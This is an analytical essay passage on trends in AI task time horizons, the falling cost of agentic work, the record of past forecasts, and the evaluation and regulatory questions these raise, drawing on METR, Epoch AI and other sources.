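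Models also progress through some parts of the time-horizon scale more easily than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following February. That easy stretch may partly explain why the doubling time since 2024 has been as short as 89 days. Beyond 30 minutes, Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling in task length, so the easy stretch gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown now.

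### Work that is harder to check

METR's trend may not hold for work that a program can't grade. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, and METR rated the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

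*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It compares time horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

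One weakness of the comparison is that Naam's extrapolated figures come from converting each model's score on Epoch AI's combined capability index into a time horizon, rather than from METR measurements. Naam also responds to the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff assign can't be done as written, no model can reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks are. A 50% threshold would be less sensitive to this problem.

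Even so, applying METR's trend to all software work would be risky. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace, and it would keep widening if time horizons on real work grew more slowly. If time horizons on messy work doubled only once a year, the price of the longest feasible task would fall by 60% a year at k = 5. Most of the expense would then be paying people to divide the work into pieces and check the results.

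### What could bend the curves

The decline would eventually slow because writing the finished code takes a minimum number of tokens. For Carlini's compiler, that minimum is about 1/140 of the output tokens that the agents wrote, or about $25 at Opus 4.6's presumed prices. At the tenfold rate, the project's cost would fall to that amount in just under three years. After that, further savings would have to come mainly from cheaper tokens or more compact code.

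A shortage of chips could also keep prices high while production costs fall. Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year. If models also needed 3.2 times less computation for the same result, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate suggests, the world could run about 15 times as many copies of the same task. If the tasks were also ten times as long, it could run only 1.5 times as many as before if computation rises in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), and about a quarter fewer than before if the exponent is 1.3. Companies competing for that capacity would bid up the price, so the longest tasks may become scarcer even as ordinary ones become plentiful.

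Developers also can't keep moving the same job to smaller models forever, if Epoch AI is right that very small ones won't be good enough for agentic work.

AI could also speed up the research that makes it cheaper. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

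If algorithmic progress in inference ran twice as fast everywhere while chips improved at the usual pace, the 3.2-fold annual saving from algorithms would become about tenfold, because two years' progress would fit into one. With cheaper chips included, costs would fall about 15-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, and the $20,000 project would cost about $90 after two years instead of $950.

That adjustment would be risky, however, because METR's estimate covers one company's overall progress, not the cost of inference, and recent trends may already include much of the speedup. The evidence is also hard to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

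Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast much earlier because of the estimate. They now expect an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, both h and k could soon rise far above their past values. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

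Forecasts of time horizons have missed in both directions. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, faster than before but without a big jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later than in the fast scenario.

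*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But the interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to justify much of a revision. The longest time horizon in METR's November update was about 27 hours, close to the original median. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the forecast may have been partly lucky.

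Few published forecasts put a price on future AI work. Epoch AI gives the example of a $50,000 job that costs $500 two years later, which can't be checked before 2028. The example assumes that the cost falls 10-fold a year, the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range of 5 to 10 times. At 5-fold a year, the job would still cost $2,000. Seven months after publishing that range, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall a year, slightly above it.

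Forecasters would have done better with some older price trends than with others. Appenzeller's 2024 estimate of a tenfold annual fall is close to the later estimates for completed work, although it was for the price of a token. Epoch AI's 2025 study would have been a worse guide. Its median decline for data since January 2024 was 200-fold a year, which would take a $20,000 project to 50 cents in two years, far less than the cost of just writing out the compiler's code. The trend was for token prices on short benchmark questions over a brief period, so there was no basis for applying the same rate to a large project.

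### Evaluation and governance

Safety evaluations need budgets large enough to show what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially on some benchmarks, and METR checks whether its agents had enough tokens before it publishes a result. A test capped at today's typical spending can miss abilities that will soon be affordable. If costs fall 5- to 13-fold a year, a tester who wants to know what $100 will buy next year could spend $500 to $1,300 on current models. This would not show what new models will add.

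Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of timing people on the same tasks for comparison. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $320,000 at $100 an hour. That cost grows with the length of the tasks, so evaluators will probably have to estimate more of the times instead of measuring them, as those estimates become more important.

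A dangerous ability that only governments and large companies can afford at first may soon become affordable to others. If costs fall 5- to 13-fold a year, a price 100 times what most users would pay falls to that level in about two to three years, and a price ten times too high takes half as long. Regulators and defenders could use this delay to prepare, but it isn't guaranteed.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that new OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, typically for a few hundred dollars or less per run. A model from a few months earlier had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so an attack on a real company could cost a different amount. Still, the result shows that models can go from failing at a task to doing it cheaply, without an expensive stage in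 between. A price that low deters few attackers, so protection depends on safeguards, control over access to the models and better defenses.

Ord has argued that rules based on training compute don't account for the capability a user can add by spending more on inference. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The presumption doesn't cover a model just below that threshold, whether a user spends $1 or $10,000 on a task, although regulators can designate the model on other grounds. Distillation creates a similar gap, because a small model trained on a larger one's output can do more than its own training compute suggests.

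Training compute is still informative, since extra inference can't fully make up for a weaker model. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, older models couldn't match the newer ones' scores within the same budgets. A rule could instead cover what a model can do at a stated budget, but regulators would have to revise the budget often. If costs fall fivefold a year, $2,000 would buy next year what $10,000 buys today.

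Regulators and forecasters also need better data from inside the companies. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish the kind of data OpenAI has released on how its models perform on real work, and criticizes the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Aggregate figures, such as success rates by task length and the average cost of a completed task, would probably reveal less about Anthropic's methods and would let outsiders test both of the projections above.
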